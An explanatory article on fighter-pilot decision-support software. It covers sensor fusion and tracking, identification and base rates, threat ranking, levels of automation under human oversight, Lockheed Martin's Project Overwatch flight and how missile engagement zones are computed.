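# Pilot decision-support software in air combat: how it sorts sensor data, ranks manoeuvres and is overseen

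## What does this software do, and what is left to the pilot?

A tactical decision aid is software that gives a fighter pilot assessments or recommendations during combat and leaves the choice to the pilot. It uses data from the aircraft's own sensors and from other friendly aircraft. Depending on the aid, it may produce an uncluttered picture of the airspace, a ranking of threats, an estimate of whose missiles could reach whom, or a suggested manoeuvre. The usual argument for such aids is that they reduce workload, since a pilot alone in a cockpit has to fly, read displays, talk on the radio and make decisions at the same time. The BBC's *What will future aerial dogfights look like?* reports that Emre Saldiran, an engineer who works on an aid for the British defence company BAE Systems, counts this information overload among the problems he wants to solve.

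### One engagement, from first contact to departure

In *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), most of whom work at a research institute of the Brazilian Air Force, reduce a long-range engagement to its basic stages so that they can simulate it thousands of times. In their scenario, two pairs of fighters want to patrol the same point. Each fighter carries four missiles with a range of up to 40 nautical miles (74 km), and the pairs start outside each other's radar range. The simulated pilots have four tactics: patrol, commit to a target, abort, and break away from an incoming missile. A real engagement is more complex but follows roughly that order.

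A pilot is flying an oval around a patrol point when a contact appears, either on the fighter's own radar or over the data link from another aircraft. Often there are several contacts, and two reports may concern the same aircraft. The software can help by combining reports from several sensors and aircraft into one set of tracks, a process called sensor fusion. A track is the software's running estimate, with uncertainty, of one object's position, speed and identity.

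The pilot then has to know whose aircraft it is. Combat identification means deciding whether a track is friendly, hostile or neutral, and what type of aircraft it is. The software can propose an identification and show how certain it is. The pilot judges whether that is certain enough to shoot, within the rules that commanders have set.

The software can rank hostile aircraft by the danger they pose or by their value as targets. A distant aircraft with its nose and missiles pointed at the pilot may be more dangerous than a closer one flying away. In the Brazilian simulation, the opponent that most threatens a pilot is in many situations also the one to attack first.

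The pilot next decides whether to engage at all. Dantas and colleagues write that pilots commonly make this decision on experience alone, and they built a program to help. It uses the situation just before the pilot commits (distance, relative height and speed, and how far each side's missiles reach) to predict how well the engagement will serve the mission. The pilot sees the prediction as a number and still decides whether to engage. They tested the program only in simulation. A simpler aid could just draw the missile engagement zone, the region in which a given missile could reach a given aircraft, which depends on how that aircraft manoeuvres.

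Once committed to an engagement, the pilot picks a course, a height and a speed. An aid can generate candidate manoeuvres, predict where each would lead and score the result. The pilot must also time the shot. Firing earlier keeps the shooter further from the enemy's missiles but gives the target more room to escape. An aid can show where the pilot stands in this trade-off, and the pilot decides whether to fire.

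Finally, the pilot leaves the fight, voluntarily or not. A pilot who aborts turns away from the most dangerous opponent. If the sensors detect an incoming missile, the simulated pilots break, turning suddenly and diving. An aid can warn the pilot and suggest which way to turn, but by then the pilot may have no time to compare directions.

### Beyond visual range and within it

That engagement took place entirely beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and long-range missiles. Combat within visual range is close combat, or dogfighting, in which pilots can see each other. Dantas and colleagues point out that no fixed distance separates the two, because the boundary depends on the conditions of the fight. Combat usually begins beyond visual range even when it ends in a dogfight, and the long-range phase is often the critical one because it determines who enters the next phase with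 an advantage.

Most of the difference in the time available comes from distance, speed and turn rate. Two fighters flying head-on at 500 knots each close at 1,000 knots, so they cover 40 nautical miles in about two minutes and 24 seconds, though either pilot can gain time by turning away. From five nautical miles, they pass each other after 18 seconds. Once they start circling, the time available depends on how long an opponent takes to bring the nose round. A fighter turning at 24 degrees per second completes half a circle in seven and a half seconds.

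An aid for long-range combat can therefore offer a comparison that takes some time to read. In a dogfight, the pilot has to divide attention between the screen and the view outside, and can probably use only a short cue. However, Dantas and colleagues note that hardly anyone gets to observe long-range combat, that historical data are scarce and that test flying is expensive, so much of what researchers know about it comes from simulation.

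### Turn rate, corner speed and energy

Software that recommends manoeuvres has to predict how the aircraft will move, using a few quantities from flight mechanics. The first is load factor, which is lift divided by weight, quoted in g. In straight and level flight it is 1 g. To turn, the pilot banks the aircraft, which tilts the lift sideways. In a level turn, the vertical part of the lift must still support the aircraft's weight, so the total lift has to increase. At 60 degrees of bank, the wings must produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight. This is a 2 g turn, and the pilot feels twice as heavy.

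The turn rate follows from the geometry, which *Turn Performance and Agility*, a chapter of the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, works through step by step. Call the weight W and the load factor n, so that the total lift is nW. Its vertical part equals W, and Pythagoras leaves W × √(n² − 1) for the sideways part. That force accelerates the aircraft sideways at g × √(n² − 1), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by the true airspeed V gives the rate at which the heading changes:

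turn rate = g × √(n² − 1) / V

The result is in radians per second, and multiplying by 57.3 converts it to degrees per second. At 6 g and 137 metres per second, the aircraft turns at about 24 degrees per second. At 6 g and twice that speed, it turns at about 12 degrees per second, and its turning circle is four times as wide.

An aircraft turns more quickly at a higher load factor and a lower speed. But the lift available grows with the square of speed, so a slow aircraft stalls before it reaches a high load factor. A fast aircraft has enough lift, but the strength of its structure limits the load factor, and the pilot's body may impose a lower limit. Corner speed is the lowest speed at which an aircraft can reach its maximum permitted load factor, and it is also the speed of the fastest turn. It is roughly the stalling speed in level flight multiplied by the square root of the maximum load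 factor. The test pilots' manual gives the example of an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots and has a limit of 7.5 g, which puts its corner speed at about 274 knots.

The engine usually lacks the thrust to sustain that fastest turn. Virginia Tech's *Accelerated Performance*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the example of an aircraft that weighs 10,000 pounds, has 5,000 pounds of thrust and is limited to 6 g. Its fastest turn is the 24 degrees per second calculated above, at 449 feet per second (266 knots) and a radius of 1,058 feet. But at that lift the drag is 6,479 pounds, which exceeds the thrust, so the aircraft must slow down or lose height.

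Specific excess power measures the shortfall. It is thrust minus drag, multiplied by speed and divided by weight, and it gives the rate at which an aircraft can gain height or speed at a given moment. For the textbook aircraft in its best turn, it is about minus 66 feet per second. The pilot can keep the speed by sinking roughly 66 feet every second, or stay level and lose nearly 3 knots every second. In a sustained turn, where the aircraft loses neither height nor speed, specific excess power is zero.

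Pilots often regard a difference of 2 to 3 degrees per second in turn rate as significant, according to Render's *Maneuver of Fixed-Wing Combat Aircraft* (2010). Over ten seconds, that adds up to 20 or 30 degrees of heading. The US Navy training text *Basic Fighter Maneuvering (BFM) Theory* explains that the faster-turning aircraft gets its nose onto the opponent first. But a comparison of turn rates leaves out how quickly each aircraft slows down. Render describes two aircraft, one of which turns faster at the start while the other has the advantage by the end. He adds that a pilot who finishes a turn short of energy has fewer options for the next one. An aid that scored manoeuvres by turn rate alone would rank the hardest available turn first, even as the aircraft ran out of speed.

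The kind of aircraft performance that matters most depends on the range of the fight. For a fighter that has to engage other fighters, Render puts high instantaneous turn rates first. An interceptor with long-range missiles benefits more from acceleration at high altitude and a good climb rate.

### How much the software does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They insist that automation changes what people do rather than just reducing their workload. They treat gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate stages, so a system can be highly automated in one and hardly at all in another.

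An earlier model used a single scale of ten levels. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US civil aviation regulator's human factors design standard, prints a version that runs from no assistance to a system that acts without human intervention. The scale is mostly about choosing and acting, and the FAA deals with filtering and presenting data under a separate heading. For air combat, it helps to put both kinds of task on one scale.

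| What the software does | Example from the engagement | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Filters information | Merges radar and data-link reports into tracks | Interprets the picture, thinks of options, chooses, acts |
| Shows consequences | Draws how far each side's missiles reach | Thinks of options, chooses, acts |
| Ranks options | Lists several manoeuvres, best first | Chooses one or none, acts |
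| Recommends one | Advises a descending left turn | Accepts or rejects it, acts |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the turn, then starts it after a short delay | Stops it in time, or lets it happen |
| Acts alone | Turns | Learns of it during or after the turn |

A tactical decision aid covers the first four rows. The FAA's list has another level just above recommending, at which the system carries out an action once the user approves it. The pilot still chooses the action, even though the software does the flying. The change is larger when the system acts unless the pilot vetoes it, because the aircraft then turns even if the pilot is too busy to respond, whereas an unanswered recommendation has no effect.

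In its guidance for civil aviation, the FAA advises designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Air combat is highly uncertain and risky, so on this advice the software should stop at the fourth row. But when a missile is incoming, waiting for a person to approve the obvious turn is also risky, and the advice does not settle how to weigh that risk against the risk of letting the software act without approval.

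Software also makes decisions in the lower rows. The pilot cannot consider a contact that it has filtered out or choose a manoeuvre that it has left off the list. The FAA asks that automated systems indicate when data are incomplete, unreliable or invalid. This helps pilots recognise poor data on the screen, but it helps less when an aircraft is missing from the screen.

### Software that flies, directs wingmen or runs the battle

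News about artificial intelligence in air combat often covers programs that fly the aircraft themselves. The BBC describes one of these alongside a BAE Systems program that advises the pilot, which Saldiran and his colleague Mevlüt Uzun have been developing. The BAE program can tell a pilot to speed up or slow down, or warn, for example, of a 70% probability of losing a fight that the pilot is about to enter. The other program, from the US military research agency DARPA's Air Combat Evolution project, flew an F-16 through combat manoeuvres with a safety pilot aboard who could switch it off. Uzun says the Americans are teaching software to fly an aircraft, which his team does not need to do.

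This distinction affects what simulated dogfights can show. A program that wins them has shown that it picks good manoeuvres when it can carry them out immediately and exactly. A pilot who receives the same manoeuvre as advice has to read it, believe it and fly it, a little later and less precisely. By then, it may no longer be the best manoeuvre. Still, the two kinds of software share much of their technique, and the BAE program also serves as the opponent in a simulator.

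Other software controls pilotless wingmen, aircraft that accompany a crewed fighter. Uncrewed Systems' *AI for fighters* lists the US Air Force's Skyborg programme in this category, separately from Air Combat Evolution. The pilot sets objectives for the wingmen and leaves the manoeuvring to the software, so the job is closer to supervising than to taking advice.

Battle-management software on the ground helps controllers and commanders decide which aircraft to send where, and when to refuel them. Its users look at a whole area and many aircraft, while the pilot's aid deals with one aircraft's next move, and the pilot may have to read its advice while pulling 6 g. The underlying reasoning can still be much the same. *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms* proposes a single system for a pilot or a mission commander, and its example scene includes a tanker and an airborne radar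 aircraft that has data on the tanker's position and status.

Some programs fit more than one of these categories. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* describes the US laboratory's own prototype, VIPR, which runs in a real-time simulation. VIPR can alert the pilot to something missed, take over the flying to save the pilot's life, and pilot several uncrewed aircraft while the human directs them. To identify what the pilot has overlooked, it estimates what the pilot intends and has noticed. The laboratory was still preparing a formal evaluation with pilots when it published this account. VIPR is a tactical decision aid when it alerts the pilot but not when it flies an aircraft, and results from one mode provide little evidence about the other.

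## How does the software sort sensor information?

The sensors on a fighter cover different parts of the sky and measure different things. Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, gave an example involving the company's F-35 stealth fighter (Aviation Today, 2018). Suppose 35 aircraft are flying near an F-35. The infrared sensor might detect all of them, but it gives only the direction of each heat source and cannot distinguish friend from foe. The electronic warfare system, which receives other aircraft's radar and radio signals, might detect 22. Only six are in the radar's field of view. That makes 63 partial observations, which the software has to combine into 35 tracks.

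Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018), in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification*, describe how the F-35's software sorts sensor data. They work for Lockheed Martin, so their paper is a better guide to the design than to its performance. The software first works out which track each new measurement belongs to, then updates that track's position, speed and identity. About once a second it ranks the tracks and checks whether each one is accurate and complete enough. If a track falls short, the software directs a sensor to collect what is missing, so a mistake in an earlier step can also affect where the sensors look next.

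### Detections, matching and the Kalman filter

A radar receives noise along with echoes, so its software needs a threshold above which a signal counts as a detection. If the threshold is too high, the radar misses faint aircraft, and if it is too low, the radar produces false alarms. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm produces about one per scan when the radar checks a million combinations of distance and direction. Early on, the infrared cameras around the F-35's fuselage had high false-alarm rates and created false target tracks, according to the 2014 annual report of Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, quoted in Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems*.

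Each new detection comes either from an object that already has a track or from one that does not. To tell which, the software predicts where each tracked object should be by now and compares the detection with the prediction. Suppose a track puts an aircraft 50,000 metres away with a standard deviation of 200 metres, which means the true distance is within 200 metres of the estimate about two times in three. The radar measures 50,300 metres with a standard deviation of 100 metres. Independent errors add as squares, so the gap between prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of √(200² + 100²), or about 224 metres. The actual gap of 300 metres is 1.3 times that, within a typical limit of three times, so the software accepts the match. It would reject a gap of 1,000 metres and start a new track.

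One aircraft shows up as two when a genuine detection falls outside the limit. A hard turn can cause this. An aircraft that begins a 6 g turn at 250 metres per second is about 115 metres from its predicted straight-line position after two seconds, and about a kilometre from it after six. If the radar gets no detections during those six seconds, the old track may carry on straight ahead while a new one starts at the aircraft's real position. Poorly aligned sensors can also produce duplicates. At 50 nautical miles (93 km), a one-degree error in direction moves the apparent position sideways by 1.6 km.

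The opposite error, showing two aircraft as one, is likely when they fly close together. At the same distance, a radar that cannot separate directions less than two degrees apart may give a single detection for two fighters flying side by side 3 km apart, leading the pilot to plan for one opponent. A wider matching limit reduces duplicates but makes the software more likely to merge two aircraft. When two aircraft cross, the software can also attach each one's detections to the other's track. Both tracks still look normal, but if one aircraft is friendly and the other hostile, their labels are swapped.

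After the match, the software uses the detection to correct the track. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. To predict, it moves the track forward at its estimated speed and heading and increases the uncertainty, because the aircraft may have manoeuvred in the meantime. To correct, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. For a single distance, the fraction of the way is

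prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the example, this is 40,000 / 50,000, or 0.8. The estimate moves 80% of the 300 metres and becomes 50,240 metres. Its standard deviation falls to about 89 metres, which is better than either the prediction or the radar alone. Had the prediction been good to 50 metres, the fraction would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have moved only 60 metres.

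The filter's typical error is lag. If the designers assume steady flight, the filter gives new measurements too little weight, and a turning aircraft's track keeps showing the old heading for a while. Assuming constant hard manoeuvring instead makes the track follow turns quickly but jitter with every noisy measurement. The 89 metres is also accurate only if the assumed 200 and 100 metres are. Lemons and colleagues write that the F-35's estimate can include acceleration for a manoeuvring aircraft and always comes with an estimate of its accuracy, though they do not name the filter.

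### Merging tracks from other aircraft

An infrared sensor gives the direction to a target but not its distance. If another fighter some way off also measures its direction to the target, the lines of direction from the two aircraft cross at the target's position. With several targets, it becomes harder to tell which lines belong together. If two fighters each have lines to three targets, the lines can cross at up to nine points, of which only three are real targets. A distance measurement or a third fighter can help eliminate the false crossings. Tracking the crossings over time can also help, because false ones often move in ways that no aircraft could.

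Data links can also cause software to count the same measurement twice. Suppose fighter A measures a contact's position with a standard deviation of 100 metres and sends the result to fighter B. B's software blends it into its own track and sends that track back. If A's software treats the returned track as a new, independent measurement, it averages the two and calculates a standard deviation of 71 metres. Counting the same measurement four times would reduce the figure to 50 metres. The original error has not changed, so the software now underestimates it and may reject the next genuine measurement, which would also give the pilot a duplicate contact.

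The remedy Frey describes in Aviation Today is for each F-35 to send the others only what its own sensors have measured. It does not share its combined picture, which includes what Frey calls "rumors" from allies. Each aircraft then combines the first-hand data itself. Frey adds that tests in which aircraft fired missiles using shared target data have been successful.

The first-hand rule works best when every aircraft follows it and formats its data the same way. F-35s exchange data with one another over a dedicated link, but they use Link 16, which is older and more widely shared, to reach other types of aircraft. Greg Lemons, the lead author of the Lockheed Martin paper, told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves a lot of leeway. Information that seems good to the sender can end up only confusing the receiving aircraft's software.

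Testers have seen several of these errors in flight. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by POGO, a watchdog group highly critical of the programme, quotes the Pentagon test office's 2016 report. When the radar and the targeting camera detected the same target, the software would display two. Pilots switched off some sensors to make the extra target disappear, which the testers called "unacceptable for combat". Tracks shared over the F-35s' own data link also split, and some vanished. Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) reports the same split and false tracks.

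A pilot who switches off a sensor to remove duplicates from the screen can also lose aircraft that only that sensor detects. In Frey's example, the electronic warfare system and the radar together detect at most 28 of the 35 aircraft, so at least seven appear only on the infrared sensor.

These findings are about ten years old and concern software that Lockheed Martin has since replaced. Lemons and colleagues acknowledge that keeping duplicates off the screen was one of the hardest parts of the design, and write that the last few software versions of the development phase were meant to reduce clutter. The newest versions are harder to assess. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, still doubts that the F-35 test team can adequately test the current round of upgrades, because too few aircraft have the necessary hardware and instruments.

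Mitchell and Schuck (2024) explain in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that engineers have to tune any practical fusion system to particular sensors and kinds of track. For a modern fighter, that means its own sensors and the aircraft it is expected to engage. A well-tested system may do very well within those limits, but a slow drone or a balloon could fall outside them.

### Identification and base rates

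A good track gives an object's position but doesn't identify whose it is. For combat identification, the software can use a coded reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder, the characteristics of the object's radar signals, the shape of its radar echo, its route and reports from other aircraft. Each kind of evidence can mislead. A correct reply strongly suggests a friend, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of an enemy, because transponders fail and civilian aircraft may not answer a military code. Knowing the type of aircraft may not be enough to identify its side either, because opposing forces can fly the same type. Both Poland and Russia, for example, have flown the MiG-29.

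The F-35's software estimates each track's affiliation, class and type, with a confidence for each. According to Lemons and colleagues, the pilot can also program a rule for what the sensors must establish, and with what confidence, before the software declares a track's identity. The pilot therefore makes part of the judgement before the fight.

The reliability of a hostile label depends heavily on the proportion of contacts that are hostile. If 100 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, and a classifier flags 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of the others, it will flag 95 hostile aircraft and 45 friendly or neutral ones. Only about 68% of the 140 flagged contacts are hostile, even though the classifier labels 95% of all contacts correctly.

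When the same classifier flags a contact as hostile, the flag is more likely to be correct in places where more of the contacts are hostile. Near a busy airline route where 2% of contacts are hostile, only 28% of flagged contacts are hostile, compared with 95% where half of all contacts are. Engineers can include the local proportion of hostile contacts in the calculation, but somebody has to estimate it, and it may change within minutes when a raid begins.

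Double counting does more harm to identification than to position estimates. Suppose one aircraft shares its classifier's result with another, which sends it back as apparently independent confirmation. Each flag multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 95/5, or 19. The odds start at 1 to 9, and one flag raises them to 19 to 9, the 68% above. If the software counts the same flag twice, the odds rise to 361 to 9, and the screen can show a probability of nearly 98% even though the evidence hasn't changed.

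A pilot who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell whether the software is 68% or 98% confident. Nor can the pilot tell how old the evidence is, or whether it is a recognised radar signal or merely a missing transponder reply. The label also omits the next most likely identity. If that is another type of enemy fighter, a mistake may matter little, but if it is an airliner, the pilot has good reason to wait. Showing "95%" without explanation would still be ambiguous, since it could mean the share of hostile aircraft that the classifier flags or the chance that this particular aircraft is hostile. Pilots' reactions to displayed uncertainty are a further complication.

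### Ranking by threat

Much of the published detail on threat ranking comes from ground-based air defence, where operators protect fixed sites. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes software that continually gives each approaching aircraft a threat value in relation to the sites, then uses these values to propose which weapon should engage which aircraft. Roux and van Vuuren's earlier review of threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA), *TEWA decision support* (2007), names two criteria, capability and intent. Capability covers the size and make-up of the group an aircraft belongs to, its distance from the site, and its weapons and sensors. The review counts both hostile and unidentified aircraft as threats. A separate system classifies the aircraft, so identification errors carry over into the ranking.

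For a fighter, the thing to protect is the aircraft itself, which moves, so the pilot's own turn can reorder the list. The time before an opponent could act also matters a great deal. Consider three invented contacts ahead of a pilot who is flying towards them. Every fighter flies at 500 knots and turns at 10 degrees per second, and enemy missiles reach 25 nautical miles when the two aircraft are flying at each other. (Real missile reach varies with height, speed and manoeuvre.)

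| Contact | Distance and course | Earliest time it could fire from nose-on |
|---|---|---|
| A, hostile fighter | 40 nautical miles, flying at the pilot | 54 seconds |
| B, hostile fighter | 30 nautical miles, flying away | About 27 seconds |
| C, unidentified | 20 nautical miles, crossing | About 9 seconds if it is an armed fighter |

Fighter B could turn round and shoot before A comes within range, so B is the greater threat on time alone. But A appears to be attacking and B leaving, so a ranking that gives weight to intent puts A first. Contact C could be an airliner, or it could be the most urgent threat of the three.

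The software combines these considerations with a scoring formula, and the choice of formula affects the order. Suppose B scores 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for intent, while C, about which less is known, scores 0.5 and 0.3. If the software multiplies the two scores, C comes out ahead with 0.15 against 0.09. If it averages them, B leads with 0.5 against 0.4. Multiplying ranks a capable aircraft that shows no sign of attacking far lower, whereas averaging keeps it near the top. The right formula depends on how much risk the designers or commanders want the pilot to take with an aircraft that might turn back, so measurement can't settle the choice.

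Intent is the least certain factor in the ranking because the software can infer it only from behaviour, such as a turn towards the pilot or a radar that switches from searching to tracking. An aircraft may point at the pilot simply because its route leads that way, and an enemy who plans to attack may fly away first. A wrong ranking can also persist. Aviation Today reports that the F-35 automatically gives nearby targets high priority and concentrates its sensors and processing on them. The software may then collect less data on a lower-ranked contact, which makes it less likely to correct a ranking that is too low. Pilots can override these priorities by asking for information about a particular target.

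### Project Overwatch

On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown an F-35 with a machine-learning model that identifies contacts. The flight took place at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada as part of Project Overwatch. According to the release, the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and put an independent combat identification on the pilot's display. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) explains that emitters are usually sources of radio signals, such as radars and communications equipment, and that the model was small enough to run on the aircraft's own computers.

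The release does not define "resolved". The *Data Fusion Lexicon* defines ambiguity resolution as ruling out an alternative once enough data show it is untenable. On that reading, the model narrowed the list of known transmitters that fitted a signal. This would be useful, but it is a smaller task than identifying any aircraft in any circumstances. Lockheed Martin has not said whether the transmitters in the test were in the air or on the ground. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) treats the technology mainly as a way to recognise ground-based missile systems.

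A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw identifications from both the existing and new systems in the same display format. The pilot could therefore compare them, but if both systems used the same received signals, their agreement was not independent confirmation. Defense News reported that the model suggested a combat target to the pilot, but the release claims only an identification and does not mention any recommendation to attack.

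After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new transmitters, retrained the model "within minutes" and reloaded it for the next flight. In the existing process, specialists at a US Air Force wing in Florida analyse unfamiliar signals and send updated data files to aircraft around the world. Breaking Defense reports that this can take months for older aircraft but only hours for a growing number of systems, so Lockheed Martin's "minutes" should often be compared with hours. Trevithick points out that the minutes cover only the reprogramming, and that nobody outside the company knows how long it took to download the data from the aircraft and load the new model.

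Lockheed Martin paid for the project itself, without a specific Air Force contract. It is also the only source for the project's results, including the claims that this was the first flight of its kind and that the model resolved the ambiguities, improved the pilot's awareness and shortened decisions. The release gives no error rates, no count of transmitters and no comparison with the existing system's output. Nobody can do the base-rate calculation above for this model without the share of false labels. The company presents the flight as a step towards "potential integration". The flight is evidence that the model can run in an F-35 and show its output to a pilot, but it provides hardly any evidence about how often that output is right.

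Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) describes another test with live sensor data. Over eight flights, a program used data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62 VISTA, an experimental aircraft, in 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet. The program controlled the aircraft instead of advising a pilot, and the test does not show whether Overwatch's labels were correct.

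### Scarce data and deception

A classifier learns from recorded examples, and air forces do not share recordings of their best equipment. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) cites this secrecy as a reason military models can be unreliable. Having few recordings also makes mistakes hard to find in testing. If developers have 20 independent recordings of one aircraft type and the classifier identifies them all correctly, its true error rate could still be 14%, since a classifier with that error rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

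The recordings may also miss how the equipment behaves in war. Trevithick describes a case from F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, then commander of an F-35 wing, said he knew from intelligence that a Russian-made SA-20 missile system was present, but his jet did not identify it. He thought it might be using a mode reserved for war, which nobody had recorded. The jet flagged the object as unknown, and personnel on the ground later updated its data. In such a case, an "unknown" label is more useful than a confident wrong one because pilots can compare it with what else they know. US Air Force doctrine from April 2025, quoted by Defense News, states that AI "lacks context sensitivity and reasoning".

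An enemy can also cause wrong labels on purpose, by making hostile equipment resemble something harmless or the reverse. Even without deception, POGO notes, the radars of missile systems often send signals much like those of radars that pose no immediate threat. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, suppose an unfamiliar or disguised signal lowers the share of hostile aircraft that the classifier flags from 95% to 60%. It then misses 40 of them instead of five. If the enemy instead makes harmless contacts look hostile, so that the classifier flags 15% of them rather than 5%, only 41% of flagged contacts are hostile. The screen would look the same in both cases, unless the software also checks whether a signal differs from everything in its training data.

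Fast retraining helps with new, genuine signals. It is riskier when the signal was a deception or the labelling tool got it wrong, because the mistake then goes into the model for the next flight. Defense News quotes a 2025 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which warns that some adversaries may be skilled at deception or manipulating data. A person who checks new labels before the model is reloaded could catch some of these errors, but checking would take up some of the minutes saved.

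## How does it work out where missiles can reach and whether to engage?

Once the software has tracked an aircraft and assigned it a probable identity, it can estimate which missiles the aircraft carries and how far they could reach. It can also estimate the reach of the pilot's own missiles. Both estimates change from second to second as the aircraft move, and the one for the enemy's missiles can be badly wrong if the identification was wrong.

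### Why a missile has no single range

A long-range air-to-air missile burns its fuel in the first part of its flight and then coasts, losing speed to drag. It is dangerous only while it is fast enough to follow its target. A fast launch aircraft gives the missile more initial speed, and a high one releases it into thin air, where there is less drag. Many missiles also climb steeply after launch to reach thinner air.

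A missile's maximum range depends heavily on these conditions. In *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated 50,000 launches of one missile against targets that did not manoeuvre. They varied the height and speed of both aircraft, the shooter's pitch and the target's direction. The greatest distance from which the missile could hit ranged from almost nothing to 41 nautical miles (76 km) in the best case, with a median of about nine (17 km). Some of the simulated combinations are ones that hardly any pilot would choose, such as firing from 1,000 feet at a target at 45,000 feet.

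What the target does after launch matters too. Suppose a missile averages 620 metres per second and stays dangerous for 65 seconds, so that it covers about 40 km. A target flying towards it at 300 metres per second covers another 19.5 km in that time, so the two can meet even if the aircraft were 60 km apart at launch. Now suppose the target turns away as soon as the missile leaves. At 12 degrees per second, a half-circle takes 15 seconds and leaves the target about as far from the shooter as when it started. It then flies away for the remaining 50 seconds and covers 15 km. The missile catches it only if the launch distance was about 25 km or less. (In practice the missile would also lose speed by following the turn.)

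The larger figure is the greatest launch distance from which the missile can hit a target that keeps flying straight. A missile fired from there will probably miss if the target manoeuvres. The smaller figure marks the edge of the no-escape zone, the launch distances from which even a hard turn away is very unlikely to save the target. The missile also has a minimum range, because it needs some distance to arm.

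Armed forces define these limits slightly differently, according to *PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on missile launches. A target inside the "no escape" zone may still get away by using countermeasures. The zone also depends on the escape manoeuvre the designers assume. In their 2021 range study, Dantas and colleagues assume a 5 g turn, which may start some time after launch. A pilot who turned harder or sooner might escape from slightly inside the zone they calculate.

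### The time between the two limits

Take the same invented missile, with a reach of 60 km against a target that flies on and 25 km against one that turns away at once. Two fighters approach head-on at 300 metres per second each, so the distance between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. The time from one limit to the other is

(60,000 − 25,000) / 600 ≈ 58 seconds

During those 58 seconds, the opponent can fire a missile that would hit if the pilot did nothing, but the pilot can still defeat it by turning away at the moment of launch. The pilot can use the time to fire first, check an uncertain identification or wait for a wingman. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice the launch and begin the turn, the fighters close another 3 km, so the last safe moment comes earlier, at 28 km, and the pilot has 53 seconds.

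The software works out both limits from an assumed missile. The table shows what happens when the display is set for the 60 km missile but the opponent carries a different one.

| Missile the opponent actually has | Outer limit | No-escape limit | Time from 60 km to the no-escape limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less reach than assumed | 48 km | 20 km | 67 seconds |
| As assumed | 60 km | 25 km | 58 seconds |
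| 20% more reach than assumed | 72 km | 30 km | 50 seconds |
| A different, longer-range type | 90 km | 40 km | 33 seconds |

If the missile reaches 20% further than estimated, the pilot has already been in range for 20 seconds when the display first shows it. For the last eight seconds before 25 km, the display also shows that the pilot can still escape when that is no longer possible. With the longer-range type, this second error lasts 25 seconds. Overestimating the missile's reach is safer, but a pilot who turns away at 25 km when turning at 20 km would have been safe loses eight seconds in which to attack.

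The pilot may not know that the opponent has fired. A missile is usually too small for radar to detect at long range, according to *BVR Gym* (2024), which describes a simulator for training software in long-range combat. Some aircraft carry a warning system that can detect the flash of a launch. If the flash comes from the direction of a tracked aircraft, the software can assume that this aircraft fired and time the missile's flight from that moment. If the system misses the flash, the pilot has to rely only on the estimated zone that the opponent's missiles can reach.

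### Computing the zone in flight

The most direct method is to simulate launches while the aircraft is flying. At each small time step, the program calculates the thrust, drag and gravity acting on the missile, moves the missile and the target, and checks how close they are. The Brazilian simulations steer the missile using proportional navigation, which turns it in proportion to how quickly the direction to the target is changing. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and target are on a collision course and the missile flies straight.

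One simulated launch shows only whether a missile hits from one distance. To find a range limit, the program can try the middle of the possible range, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. Narrowing 100 km down to about 100 metres takes ten launches. Finding two limits for each of six threats in 36 directions would take 4,320 launches per display update. For the PoKER paper, Dantas and colleagues simulated 10 million launches in about 40 days on a server processor, or one every third of a second. At that rate, a single update would take 25 minutes. They wrote their simulator in R, a language meant for statistics, and a purpose-built program would be far quicker. But designers usually gain some of the speed by simplifying the simulation, for example by treating the missile as a point, taking longer time steps or trying only one escape manoeuvre.

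The more common method is to run the simulations on the ground in advance. The aircraft then carries either a table of the results, with software that interpolates between entries, or a formula fitted to them. The missile model can be detailed because it doesn't have to run in flight. However, the results are less accurate between the stored cases, and even less accurate outside them.

Dantas and colleagues fitted a neural network to their 50,000 launches, which had taken about seven hours to simulate. On launches left out of training, its estimate of the outer limit was off by an average of 0.58 nautical miles (1.1 km), a distance covered in less than two seconds at a closing speed of 600 metres per second. But before training, they had removed every case with a limit above about 33 nautical miles as a statistical outlier. Those are the launches in which the missile reaches furthest, where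 an accurate estimate matters most to a pilot under attack. The removal may have mattered less for the group's purpose, which was to give simulated pilots the information that real pilots see on their displays. The group later studied ground-launched missiles in *Real-Time Surface-to-Air Missile Engagement Zone Prediction Using Simulation and Machine Learning* (2023).

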